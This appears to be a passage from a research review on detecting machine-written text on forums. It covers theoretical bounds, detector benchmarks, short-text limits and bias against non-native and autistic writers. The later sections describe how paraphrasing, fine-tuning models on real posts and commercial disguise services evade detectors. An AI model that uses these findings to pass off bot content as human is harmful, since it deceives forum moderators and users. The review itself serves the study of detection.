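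Real detectors will usually fall short of the ceiling. The best possible detector flags a comment whenever a model would be more likely than a person to write it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this rule achieves the largest possible gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, whatever the distributions are. But the rule is guaranteed to reach the ceiling at only one threshold, so at a TV of 0.1 the best achievable AUROC can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.595. Following the rule also requires knowing how likely a person and a model would each be to write every comment. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows either probability, and that machine-written comments come from a mixture of many models.

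The inequality can also be used to get a lower bound on the TV from test results. On a test set that is half human and half machine, no detector's accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2. A detector that is right 75% of the time therefore shows that the TV is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. Low accuracy doesn't show that the TV is small, because a better detector might exist.

### What more text adds

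The ceiling for a single comment can be very low even when the ceiling for an account is high. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account suspected of being a bot, where an investigator can collect many posts. If the posts are independent draws from the same source, the TV between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows. Their proof gives this estimate of how many posts are enough:

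$$n \ge \frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\text{AUROC}}\right)$$

With a TV of 0.1, a detector needs about 530 posts to reach an AUROC of 0.99. Halving the TV to 0.05 quadruples the number to about 2,120. These figures are approximate because the proof assumes the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling.

Pooling comments from the same account makes detection more accurate. Suppose the first sentence is longer than twelve words in 55% of machine comments and 45% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance is then 0.1. A detector that flags any single comment with a long first sentence catches 55% of machine comments and wrongly flags 45% of human ones, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Among 400 comments from one account, about 180 would have long first sentences if the source were human and about 220 if it were a machine, with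 a standard deviation of about 10 in each case. A threshold of 200 is two standard deviations from both averages, so it misclassifies only about 2% of human accounts and 2% of machine accounts.

Some differences can be detected from far fewer comments. If 10% of a model's comments contained a phrase that no person ever writes, and the model otherwise wrote exactly like people, the TV would again be 0.1. But 44 comments would be enough to catch the model 99% of the time, with no false positives.

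The theorem's weak point is its assumption that comments are independent, to which Sadasivan and colleagues object in a later version of their paper. An account's comments all come from one person with settled habits, while the theorem treats each as if it came from a new person chosen at random. If people write long openings in 45% of their comments on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, about 31% of them will do so in more than 50% of their comments. The detector will keep flagging these people, because collecting more comments only makes their high rate more certain. A detector that counts many features could still separate them from the model, unless their habits match the model's on all of those features.

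Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a theorem for dependent texts. They sort the texts into groups, such as sentences on one topic, and give each group a number $\rho$ from 0 to 1 for how strongly each text follows the average of the earlier ones. The more dependent the texts are, the more of them the detector needs. However, if all of an account's comments form a single group, the proof works only when $\rho$ is below about half the TV. At a TV of 0.1, $\rho$ would have to be below 0.05, and it could easily be higher for a person with strong habits.

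Both theorems also assume that the account's comments are either all human-written or all machine-written. If a person pastes in a model's answer for one comment in ten and writes the rest, the TV between that account's comments and ordinary human ones is a tenth of what it would be if the model wrote them all. By the same formula, detection would then require about 53,000 comments instead of 530.

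A longer comment can also provide more evidence, although its words are far from independent. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved, without assuming independence, that as a model's text gets longer, its average surprisal (how improbable the model rated each token) converges to the average expected from the model's next-token probabilities. A long text that stays well away from that value almost certainly did not come from that model with the same settings, but a person could also write text that matches it. The test also requires the right model's probabilities.

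Chakraborty and colleagues tested how extra text affects detection, using news articles and Wikipedia passages. Giving a simple word-counting classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, doubling the evidence would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else in the setup probably helped. When they paraphrased the machine text, detection fell by about 15%, but it still improved with length.

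### Whether better models write more like people

The pessimistic forecast holds only if the total variation distance between machine and human text shrinks as models improve. In their original abstract, Sadasivan and colleagues predicted that even the best detector might do only slightly better than guessing against a sufficiently advanced model imitating human text. The journal version is more cautious, and its abstract offers "insights into the fundamental challenges of reliable detection". *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, arguing that the purpose of training is to reduce the divergence between machine and human text, which would make detection "information-theoretically impossible" in the limit.

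This argument is strongest for base models, which developers train only to predict text. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already linked prediction to detection. For a fixed false-positive rate and independent tokens, the best detector's miss rate on $n$ tokens falls roughly as

$$2^{-n\,[H(P,Q) - H(P)]}$$

where $H(P,Q)$ is the model's average surprise at human text, in bits per token, and $H(P)$ is the surprise that even a perfect predictor would have. If the model's excess surprise is 0.05 bits per token, the detector misses about 3% of 100-token texts. A better model with half the excess would escape 18% of the time. At 20 tokens the formula gives 50% and 71%, though it is less accurate for texts that short.

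*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if training drives a language model's prediction error low enough, no recurrent neural network below a given size can distinguish the model's output from its training data over a limited stretch of text. A larger detector might still succeed. The training data also include many kinds of writing, so a model that matches them overall won't necessarily write a convincing reply in a particular forum.

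The argument is weaker for AI assistants, because post-training rewards helpful, polished answers whether or not a typical person would have written them. Sadasivan and colleagues based their evidence for a shrinking total variation distance partly on estimates for GPT-2, a 2019 model that had no such training.

Anand and colleagues, whose comparison of base and post-trained models is described above, also measured the shift without a detector. For each word in a passage, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of pre-2023 text. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the longest runs on average, followed by base models and then post-trained models. Some of the human passages may have come from the same sources as the collection, which would inflate the human figure. That overlap can't explain the gap between base and post-trained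 models, because both continued the same openings.

A more capable model need not write more like the average forum user. It may know more, make fewer mistakes and organize its answers better, any of which could make it easier to recognize. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models imitating users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and found no benefit from size. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no more humanlike than much smaller models, and base models were generally harder to detect than assistants. All nine were far less capable than the strongest models of 2026, so the experiment doesn't rule out that much greater capability would help.

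*Represented but misread* (2026) compared students' real messages with messages from current models told to sound like a private group chat. The models no longer wrote formally, but they overshot, using more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students did. Most of the post-trained models that judged the messages still treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, even though that difference had reversed. Their errors are consistent with a large total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, because a detector can fail by relying on the wrong difference.

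Training a model to imitate forum users is a more serious threat to detection. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared human tweets with tweets from GPT-4o, before and after further training on real ones. The ordinary version wrote longer, more repetitive tweets with too many hashtags. The retrained version was closer to the human tweets on almost every feature measured. But matching people on each feature separately doesn't necessarily make the total variation distance (TV) small, because the combinations can still differ. For example, people might use hashtags mainly in short tweets, while the model spreads the same number evenly across short and long ones.

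Pagan and colleagues had less success with retraining, which made some assistants harder to detect but often made base models easier to detect. Showing a model ten of the user's earlier replies, and then relevant posts by the same user, worked more consistently. The researchers also generated 20 replies at a time and kept the one that a simple classifier rated most human. A separate detector trained on the results was still right about 70–80% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.4 to 0.6. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers told the models to write one-sentence replies, while real users write replies of any length. The replies that were hardest to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the user had said.

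The assistant style may be fairly easy to remove. Anand and colleagues estimated the average difference between the internal activity of a post-trained model and that of its base version, then subtracted that component as the post-trained model wrote. For 8 of 11 models, the share of texts that the detector Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. The outputs stayed relevant and coherent in the examples the researchers examined, so at least some of what makes assistants recognizable is separate from what makes them useful. These results don't show that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text has become small, since a detector trained on the altered text might find other differences.

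The TV could also shrink as people pick up habits from the machine text they read. Geng and Poibeau expect this to narrow the gap but not close it completely. Chakraborty and colleagues also think an exact match is unlikely, because human writers are so varied. Even without an exact match, a moderator may be unable to classify a single short comment reliably. If a model reached a TV of 0.1 on comments of that length, several hundred independent samples would in principle be enough to detect it, but no detector could catch more than 11% of its individual comments at a 1% false-positive rate.

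## Tests of detectors on current models and on short texts

On long documents, the best detectors of November 2026 caught about 97% of fully machine-written text and wrongly flagged almost no human writing. On 50-token passages (under 40 words), the best of three older detectors caught 22% while wrongly flagging about 5% of human passages. The two experiments also used different detectors, so length explains only part of the gap.

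### Long documents

The 97% figure comes from Desai and colleagues, who prompted general-purpose models to judge a text's ideas and prose separately. They pooled 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. People wrote 11,689 of the documents and models wrote 16,149. In another 8,539, a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas, and in the remaining 50, people had retold a model's ideas in their own words. Ten general-purpose models judged every document, and all 72 models in the study judged a sample of 860.

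The table shows how three of the ten performed on prose, alongside Pangram 4.1 and ProseLens, a trained detector from the University of Maryland.

| Detector | Fully machine-written texts caught | Machine prose with human ideas caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
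| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| ProseLens | 93.9% | 45.7% | 0.03% |

The false-positive rates in the last column come from 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human. Carbon flagged one of them and Pangram none, though with a sample this size Pangram's true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The researchers had set aside another 2,002 human documents, including everything not in English and some web pages that seemed to contain machine translation or machine-written summaries. Over all 11,689 human documents, Carbon's accuracy was 99.7%, meaning it flagged about 35 instead of one. Some of those flags may have correctly detected machine translation, but a moderator can't exclude such posts before running the detector.

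Text that a model had only edited was much harder to detect. The benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as machine-written, and in one dataset the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Labeling such a document human is hardly a mistake, and would be correct on a forum that permits proofreading. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these documents.

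Models have become better detectors as their general capabilities have improved. On the 860-document sample, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) labeled 75% of the prose correctly, about halfway between GPT-4o and the best models of November 2026. Across 61 models, accuracy on prose and ideas together correlated at 0.94 with a standard index of capability. But even new small models can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, wrongly flagged 18% of the human documents in the full collection. A moderator who pastes comments into a cheap model may therefore get much worse results than the table suggests.

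The datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the documents in training. To check, the researchers tried 200 stories newer than the models' training data, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also tried 1,000 news articles published after all the models were released. The strongest models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles, so it is unclear how often the models and Pangram were both wrong.

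Some of the authors have a stake in the results. Bradley Emi works at Pangram and co-wrote its 2024 technical report, and another author works at Google DeepMind. Pangram also donated credits for the research. But Pangram gains little from a finding that general-purpose models match its product at a lower price. The evaluation company Vals AI had also reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

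The choice of texts is a bigger problem for forums. The documents averaged 751 words, while about three-quarters of the Reddit comments in *Machines in the Crowd* had fewer than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Reddit is also only one of eight sources in a dataset that makes up 5% of the collection, so the overall figures would barely change if every detector failed on Reddit text.

### Unfamiliar kinds of text

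A detector's error rates on benchmarks may not hold on the text that people post. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a test of Pangram 4 on 20,100 ordinary web pages from a control period, used as a sample of human writing. Pangram flagged two of the pages, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593, or 8%. Pangram classified no passage in those 1,593 pages as machine-written or AI-assisted. Pangram's very low false-positive rate on benchmarks therefore carried over to ordinary web pages. It was weaker outside English, where it caught 71% of the machine-written texts in a benchmark, compared with 36% for the open detector.

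Simpler classifiers transfer badly. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 features of a text, such as its vocabulary, repetition and readability. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. The human texts in the first benchmark came largely from fiction and from writers disguising their style. Those in the second came from places such as Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow, and machine text resembled them more closely.

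Classifiers that did well on their own benchmark did substantially worse on other kinds of text and on the output of other models. The features that most influenced the verdicts also differed markedly between the two benchmarks. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had partly learned the peculiarities of each benchmark. The features that worked best within a benchmark were also the most sensitive to formatting and text length, both of which differ between essays and comments.

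*CrisisFake* cites MultiSocial, a benchmark covering 22 languages and five social platforms, in which the choice of platform also affected how well detectors trained and transferred. Most earlier benchmarks had focused on longer English prose.

### Newer detectors against newer writers

A detector that keeps improving on a fixed set of texts could still be getting worse at detecting text from new models. Many of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used are older than the models they tested as detectors, so much of the machine text came from weaker models. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, separated the effect of better detectors from that of better writers by testing 15 models from three generations in both roles.

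The study used 1,000 human texts on a wide range of topics and a matching prompt for each. Every model answered every prompt, usually with a target of 150 to 300 words. The instructions required plain prose without headings or lists, so that formatting couldn't reveal which texts were machine-written. Each model then judged the human texts and all 15,000 machine texts, which produced 233,428 usable verdicts.

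| Models acting as detectors | Missed text from 2023–early 2024 models | Missed text from 2024–25 models | Missed text from 2026 models | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The 2026 models missed about twice as much text from their own generation as from the earlier ones, so newer writing is harder to recognize. But the detectors' improvement far outweighed this. When the 2024–25 models judged machine text from their own period, they missed 39.6% of it and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts. When the 2026 models judged 2026 text, they missed 13.4% and wrongly flagged 3.6%.

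These averages cover detectors of very uneven accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, was right 99.2% of the time. Text by Claude Opus 4.7 was the hardest to recognize, and the 15 detectors averaged 73% accuracy on it. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models judging their own writing, although an earlier study had found that models are especially good at recognizing it. Four models did significantly better on their own text than on text by other models of the same generation, three did significantly worse, and the other eight showed no significant difference.

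The models' explanations also conflicted. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice as signs of a human author. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classified the same text as machine-written, citing its predictable transitions and uniform tone.

The false-positive rates may be somewhat too low, because the human texts come from a public 2024 benchmark that the 2026 models may have been trained on. Even if the rates are accurate, 3.6% is too high for most forums. If 2% of a forum's comments were machine-written and a detector performed like the average 2026 model on 2026 text, about a third of the comments it flagged would be machine-written.

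### Passages of 10 to 200 tokens

Janga and Zhan tested much shorter texts, from about 8 to 150 words. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and the machine passages came from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The detectors were Binoculars and two simpler scores that use GPT-2. The log-likelihood score averages the log probability GPT-2 assigns to each token, and the log-rank score uses each token's rank in GPT-2's list of predictions.

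The researchers set a threshold for each length by comparing a passage's score with the scores of human passages of the same length. With 999 human passages, a new passage counts as machine-written only if at most 49 of them score as high or higher. This holds the false-positive rate at 5% on average. The table shows the share of machine passages that each detector caught at that threshold.

| Length in tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood | Log-rank |
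|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 37.0% |

On 10-token passages, the two simpler scores flagged a smaller share of machine text than of human text. Binoculars did better, but if 2% of a forum's comments were machine-written, only about 8% of the 50-token comments it flagged would be machine-written.

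#### How long a text has to be

Janga and Zhan also derive a minimum length for detectors that average a score over tokens. Suppose that machine tokens score $d$ higher than human ones on average, and that the standard deviation of the token scores is $s_h$ for human text and $s_m$ for machine text. The detector then needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{a\,s_h + b\,s_m}{d}\right)^2$$

tokens. The bell curve supplies $a$ and $b$: $a$ is 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate, and $b$ is 0.84 for catching 80% of machine texts. The number $r$, between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that neighboring tokens partly repeat each other's evidence.

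In the paper's simulated example, machine tokens score 0.25 higher than human ones on average, both standard deviations are 1, and $r$ is 0.54. The fraction in the brackets is then 3.17/0.25, or about 12.7. Squaring it gives 161, and dividing by 0.54 gives 298 tokens, or roughly 220 words. Accepting 5% false positives would reduce the number of tokens needed to about 184. If the models wrote more like people and the difference in averages fell to 0.125, the number needed would quadruple to nearly 1,200, and no choice of threshold could reduce it without allowing more errors.

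According to the formula, the log-likelihood score needs about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of real machine-written passages at a 5% false-positive rate. The formula assumes that average scores don't change with passage length, but the gap between this detector's human and machine averages shrank from 0.46 at 200 tokens to 0.13 at 10. Very short passages were therefore even less informative than the square-root rule predicts.

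#### Declining to judge

A confident label on a ten-word comment can mislead its reader, so Janga and Zhan propose that detectors sometimes withhold one. The user chooses the lowest acceptable catch rate. For each text length, the program estimates the detector's catch rate on passages known to be machine-written. If even the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval is below the user's minimum, the program reports insufficient evidence for every text of that length. Because the rule depends only on a text's length, not its score, it doesn't change the false-positive rate for the texts that the detector does judge.

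With a minimum of 80%, the rule prevented all three detectors from returning a result at any length. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars could return one, and only at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, all three could return results at 200 tokens, but none could at 100 or below. Pangram's requirements also exclude short texts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), which used Pangram version 3, left out samples shorter than 70 tokens to meet those requirements and notes that the detector works best on more than 100 words of complete sentences.

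#### What stronger detectors might manage

The results for these three detectors don't establish how much evidence a short text contains. None of the three was trained to tell human from machine text, and two depend on a very old model. At 200 tokens, or about 150 words, Binoculars detected 59% of machine passages. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99% of the time on texts of mostly 150 to 300 words. The texts and writers differed, but a gap this large suggests that Binoculars doesn't use much of the available evidence. Single comments can also be distinctive. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the account behind 31% of the recent Reddit comments that Desai and colleagues showed it.

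A rough calculation nevertheless suggests that a detector can be excellent on long documents and poor on comments. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's judgments behaved like an average over tokens, with scores that followed bell curves. Catching 97% of machine texts at a 0.01% false-positive rate on 751-word documents would require human and machine averages about 5.6 standard deviations apart. A 50-word comment is one-fifteenth as long, which would reduce the separation to about 1.5 standard deviations. Carbon would then catch only about a fifth of machine comments at a 1% false-positive rate. The true figure could be quite different, because general-purpose models don't average over tokens and a single odd phrase may be enough to classify a short comment.

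### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Pagan and colleagues ran what they call a computational Turing test, in which a program, instead of a person, has to tell human and machine writing apart. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 X users, 492 members of the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Nine open models then wrote replies in the style of these users. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used to sort texts, on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on replies it had not seen.

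When a model was given only a description of the user, BERT was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The researchers then used the methods described earlier to make the replies more humanlike. The best prompts and retraining lowered BERT's accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points in most cases, and choosing among 20 candidate replies typically lowered it by another 5 to 10, leaving it at 70% to 80%. Human and machine replies were consistently hardest to tell apart on X.

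Calibration did least to remove differences in tone. A reply's toxicity remained a useful clue on all three platforms, and it became more important on X and Reddit as other differences shrank. Some models still expressed positive emotion differently from people on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion differently on Reddit. Calibration was better at correcting habits such as the number of hashtags and emojis on X. After calibration, average word length became the most useful clue on every platform.

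The 80% accuracy overstates how useful the classifier would be on a forum with few machine-written comments, because half of the replies in the test were machine-written. If the classifier made both kinds of error equally often, it would flag 20% of human replies. On a forum where 2% of comments are machine-written, only about 7.5% of the comments it flagged would be machine-written. A program that labeled every comment human would be 98% accurate on that forum but would detect no machine-written ones.

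The classifier also trained on labeled replies from the same model and platform that it was tested on. A moderator has no such labels, and the machine-written comments on a forum may come from many models and prompts. Eight of the nine models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion. The leading assistants, which people can also use to write comments, are much more capable. BERT is small and dates from 2018, so a better detector with the same training data might have scored higher. Still, 70% to 80% is probably optimistic for a classifier like this on an ordinary forum.

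Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, found that retraining made a model considerably harder to detect. They showed the open model Qwen3 8B three of an X user's earlier replies, with the posts they answered, and had it write the user's next reply. They also retrained copies of the model on real examples, 5,000 in English and 5,000 in German, which took about 100 minutes per language on one graphics processor. A classifier then sorted replies by whether a person, the ordinary model or a retrained model wrote them. In English, with the best combination of features, its F1 was 0.80 for the ordinary model but only 0.64 for the retrained one and 0.65 for people, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

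This conflicts with Pagan and colleagues' finding that retraining often backfired. The two studies used different models, prompts and classifiers, any of which could explain the conflict. Münker and colleagues tested only one model, on political discussions from early 2023, so their result shows that such retraining can work, but not that it usually will.

### Whether detection has become worse

Detection of machine-written texts of a few hundred words has improved since 2024. In these tests, text from newer models was somewhat harder to recognize, but detectors improved by more than enough to make up for it. This contradicts the claim that better models must make detection worse, at least for text that nobody has tried to disguise. It is consistent with the theoretical bound, which allows good detection as long as machine and human writing differ.

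The improvement depends on replacing old detectors. The 2024–25 models that Yuan and colleagues tested as detectors missed 48% of text from 2026 models, compared with 40% of text from their own generation. A moderator who switched from one of them to a 2026 model would have seen detection get much better.

None of these experiments compares successive generations of text-generating models and detectors on comments of a few dozen words, so they can't show whether detection at that length is getting easier or harder. The evidence also conflicts on whether more capable models are harder to detect in short posts. Pagan and colleagues found no advantage for their largest model. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that text from smaller models tended to be easier to detect. It also found that its best detector's AUROC rose by about 7.5% as posts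 grew from 50 characters to more than 150.

Short comments were already hard to judge with older detectors, so poor results on them today are not evidence that detection has become worse. Length also made a larger difference than the age of the writing model. Binoculars caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens and 22% at 50, a drop of 37 percentage points. The 2026 detectors' miss rate was about 7 points higher on text from 2026 models than on text from 2024–25 models. Researchers could test whether short comments are becoming harder to judge by repeating the experiment by Yuan and colleagues with replies of 20 to 50 words in the conversational style of a real forum.

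## Where detectors go wrong: disguised machine text and misjudged human writers

People can disguise a machine-written comment by rewording it or by using a model trained to imitate forum members. Simple rewording often does little to hide machine text from a good detector, but methods designed to evade detection can defeat some detectors almost completely. Detectors also mistakenly flag people whose writing resembles a model's.

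### Reworded and edited text

When one model rewords another's text, the result is still machine-written. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two question-and-answer collections and had a small model reword them, first lightly and then heavily. After light rewording, every detector separated the answers from human ones at least as well as before. Even after heavy rewording, no detector's AUROC fell below 0.857 on one of the collections. But heavy rewording moved the machine texts' scores toward 0.5, the usual cutoff for calling a text machine-written, so a detector could miss a text while still scoring it above most human ones.

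*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found something similar with Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC was 0.95 on untouched machine documents and 0.96 on reworded ones. As a defense, the study also tried paraphrasing every document before scoring it, since someone who crafts a text to evade a detector can't control how a paraphraser will change it. Scoring five paraphrases of each document lowered the AUROC to 0.81 for the untouched texts and 0.77 for the reworded ones, because the paraphraser had overwritten much of the original author's style, human or machine.

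How well detectors catch machine-reworded text depends heavily on who wrote the first draft. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human news articles, stories and web texts. For each original, four small open models each wrote a matching text, reworded it, and also reworded the human original. With false positives held at 1%, Binoculars caught 93.5% of the models' own texts and 83.0% of the reworded versions, but only 15.1% of the human texts that a model had reworded. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2%, 78.3% and 30.8%. Whether the low rates for reworded human texts are a failure depends on the forum's rules. Moderators who ban AI editing would miss most violations, while those who allow it would want none of these texts flagged.

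Commercial detectors are more sensitive to editing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, though they describe the changes as light edits. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When the model instead wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram missed about 3% and GPTZero about 15%.

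Karr and colleagues then ran the machine-written and rewritten abstracts through a commercial service that disguises AI text. Both detectors now missed at least 96% of them. The detectors were therefore far more likely to catch a writer who openly used a model to polish a draft than one who had a model write everything and then paid to hide it. The disguised abstracts were about a quarter longer, and the researchers didn't check whether they still meant the same thing, so the service may have made them worse.

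The disguise did not work on GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, which missed only 20% to 31% of the disguised texts, slightly fewer than before the disguise. But it also flagged 47% of the original abstracts from 2013–15, so its results were of little use. The experiment did not include the much more accurate general-purpose models of late 2026 or the newer versions of Pangram, which might do better.

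### Models that imitate forum users

Training a model further on real posts makes its output harder to detect than rewording does. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko tested this in *When Detection Fails*, using tweets on 11 controversial topics. A classifier trained on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o was 99.9% accurate at detecting that model's output. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o on real tweets, even a classifier trained on the retrained model's output was only 71.6% accurate. The accuracy of GPTZero, which they used without modification, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

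A moderator would not normally have labeled examples from the exact model behind a suspicious post. When Dawkins and colleagues trained classifiers on text from ordinary models, the classifiers were only 50% to 56% accurate on text from retrained models. They also trained classifiers on text from related retrained models and concluded that detection isn't feasible while the exact model stays private. Their results for GPT-4o are slightly better. A classifier trained on a related model's tweets reached 69%, compared with 72% for one trained on the right model's tweets, so most of the detectable difference carried over, although it was small even with the right model.

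For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected 73,521 messages in 17 languages by 6,326 people on Reddit and the messaging service Telegram. They then had two open models, with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, write a message in place of each real one, imitating the person who wrote it and roughly matching its length. In some cases the models could also use the person's earlier conversations. The researchers tested existing detectors on the results and trained new ones on part of the data, using different people's messages for training and testing.

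Existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.70, while the best new ones reached 0.96 to 0.97. The table compares Binoculars with the strongest new classifier on this test.

| Messages tested | Binoculars (AUROC) | New classifier (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 characters | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 50–150 characters | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Reddit | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Telegram | 0.68 | 0.95 |
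| Written by the smaller model | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Written by the larger model | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Without the person's earlier conversations | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| With the person's earlier conversations | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| From real bots on Twitter | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Within the main dataset, message length affected detection the most, and the platform had little effect. The new classifier's AUROC was at least 0.93 in every language except Chinese, where it was 0.73. The larger model's messages were harder to detect, but the two models came from different companies, so size may not be the only reason.

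A detector can reach an AUROC of 0.97 only if the total variation distance between the human and machine messages is at least 0.75, so the existing detectors did badly on text that differed a great deal from human writing. Some of the difference was superficial. For example, the human messages contained links about seven times as often. Imitators could remove a clue like that once they knew about it.

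The last row of the table is the most relevant to a forum. It comes from a 2023 collection of Twitter accounts run by language models, which researchers found through posts that gave the bots away. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the new classifier would catch about 62% of the imitated messages at a 1% false-positive rate, but only about 6% of the real bots' messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect more advanced bots to be even harder to detect, because these were early ones that had exposed themselves.

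Retraining a detector thus restores most of its accuracy when the new examples resemble the text it will classify, and much less when they don't. Similarly, a classifier trained on the MultiSocial benchmark had an AUROC of 0.97 on data like its training data and 0.58 on the Twitter bots.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence that detectors treat some human writers unfairly is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays and made almost no errors on the others, according to the version reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. False flags became much less common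 when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and more common when they had it simplify the American essays. The detectors apparently treated a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine writing.

Later detectors vary so much that the finding no longer holds as a general rule. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on about 105,000 manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and a simple score based on word ranks flagged all of them. The last result probably reflects a badly placed threshold. Park and colleagues converted the scores of all 13 detectors to a common scale and applied one fixed cutoff, and they warn that the absolute rates depend on that choice.

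The study also tested versions of the manuscripts that native-speaking editors had corrected by hand. If non-native phrasing were the main cause of the false flags, the corrected versions should have drawn fewer of them. The rate fell from 17% to 8% for MAGE, a trained classifier, but rose from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT. The study did not include native writers for comparison or test any commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company.

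Detectors that are fair to non-native writers on essays may still be unfair to them on forum comments. In response to the 2023 study, the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin tested its own detector and found a significant disadvantage for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Most forum comments are shorter than that.

### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that others often accuse them of using AI. One professor, accused of having a machine write their emails, called such accusations a common experience for autistic people. Chambers and Kelley looked for evidence of such a bias in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. They collected one post per person from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people and 12 general ones with a similar style of personal story.

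Chambers and Kelley cut 33,216 posts to 300 words each because the general posts were longer and length affected the scores. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts in the likely-autistic group and 1.2% in the general group. After adjusting for several features of the text, the odds of being flagged were about 50% higher in the likely-autistic group. The difference is statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. Perplexity was about the same in the two groups, or slightly higher in the likely-autistic one, so Liang and colleagues' explanation for non-native writers doesn't fit. The groups also differed in topic, and a forum is only a rough guide to whether its members are autistic. Chambers and Kelley think this imprecision hides part of the real difference, which is plausible if the grouping errors were mostly random.

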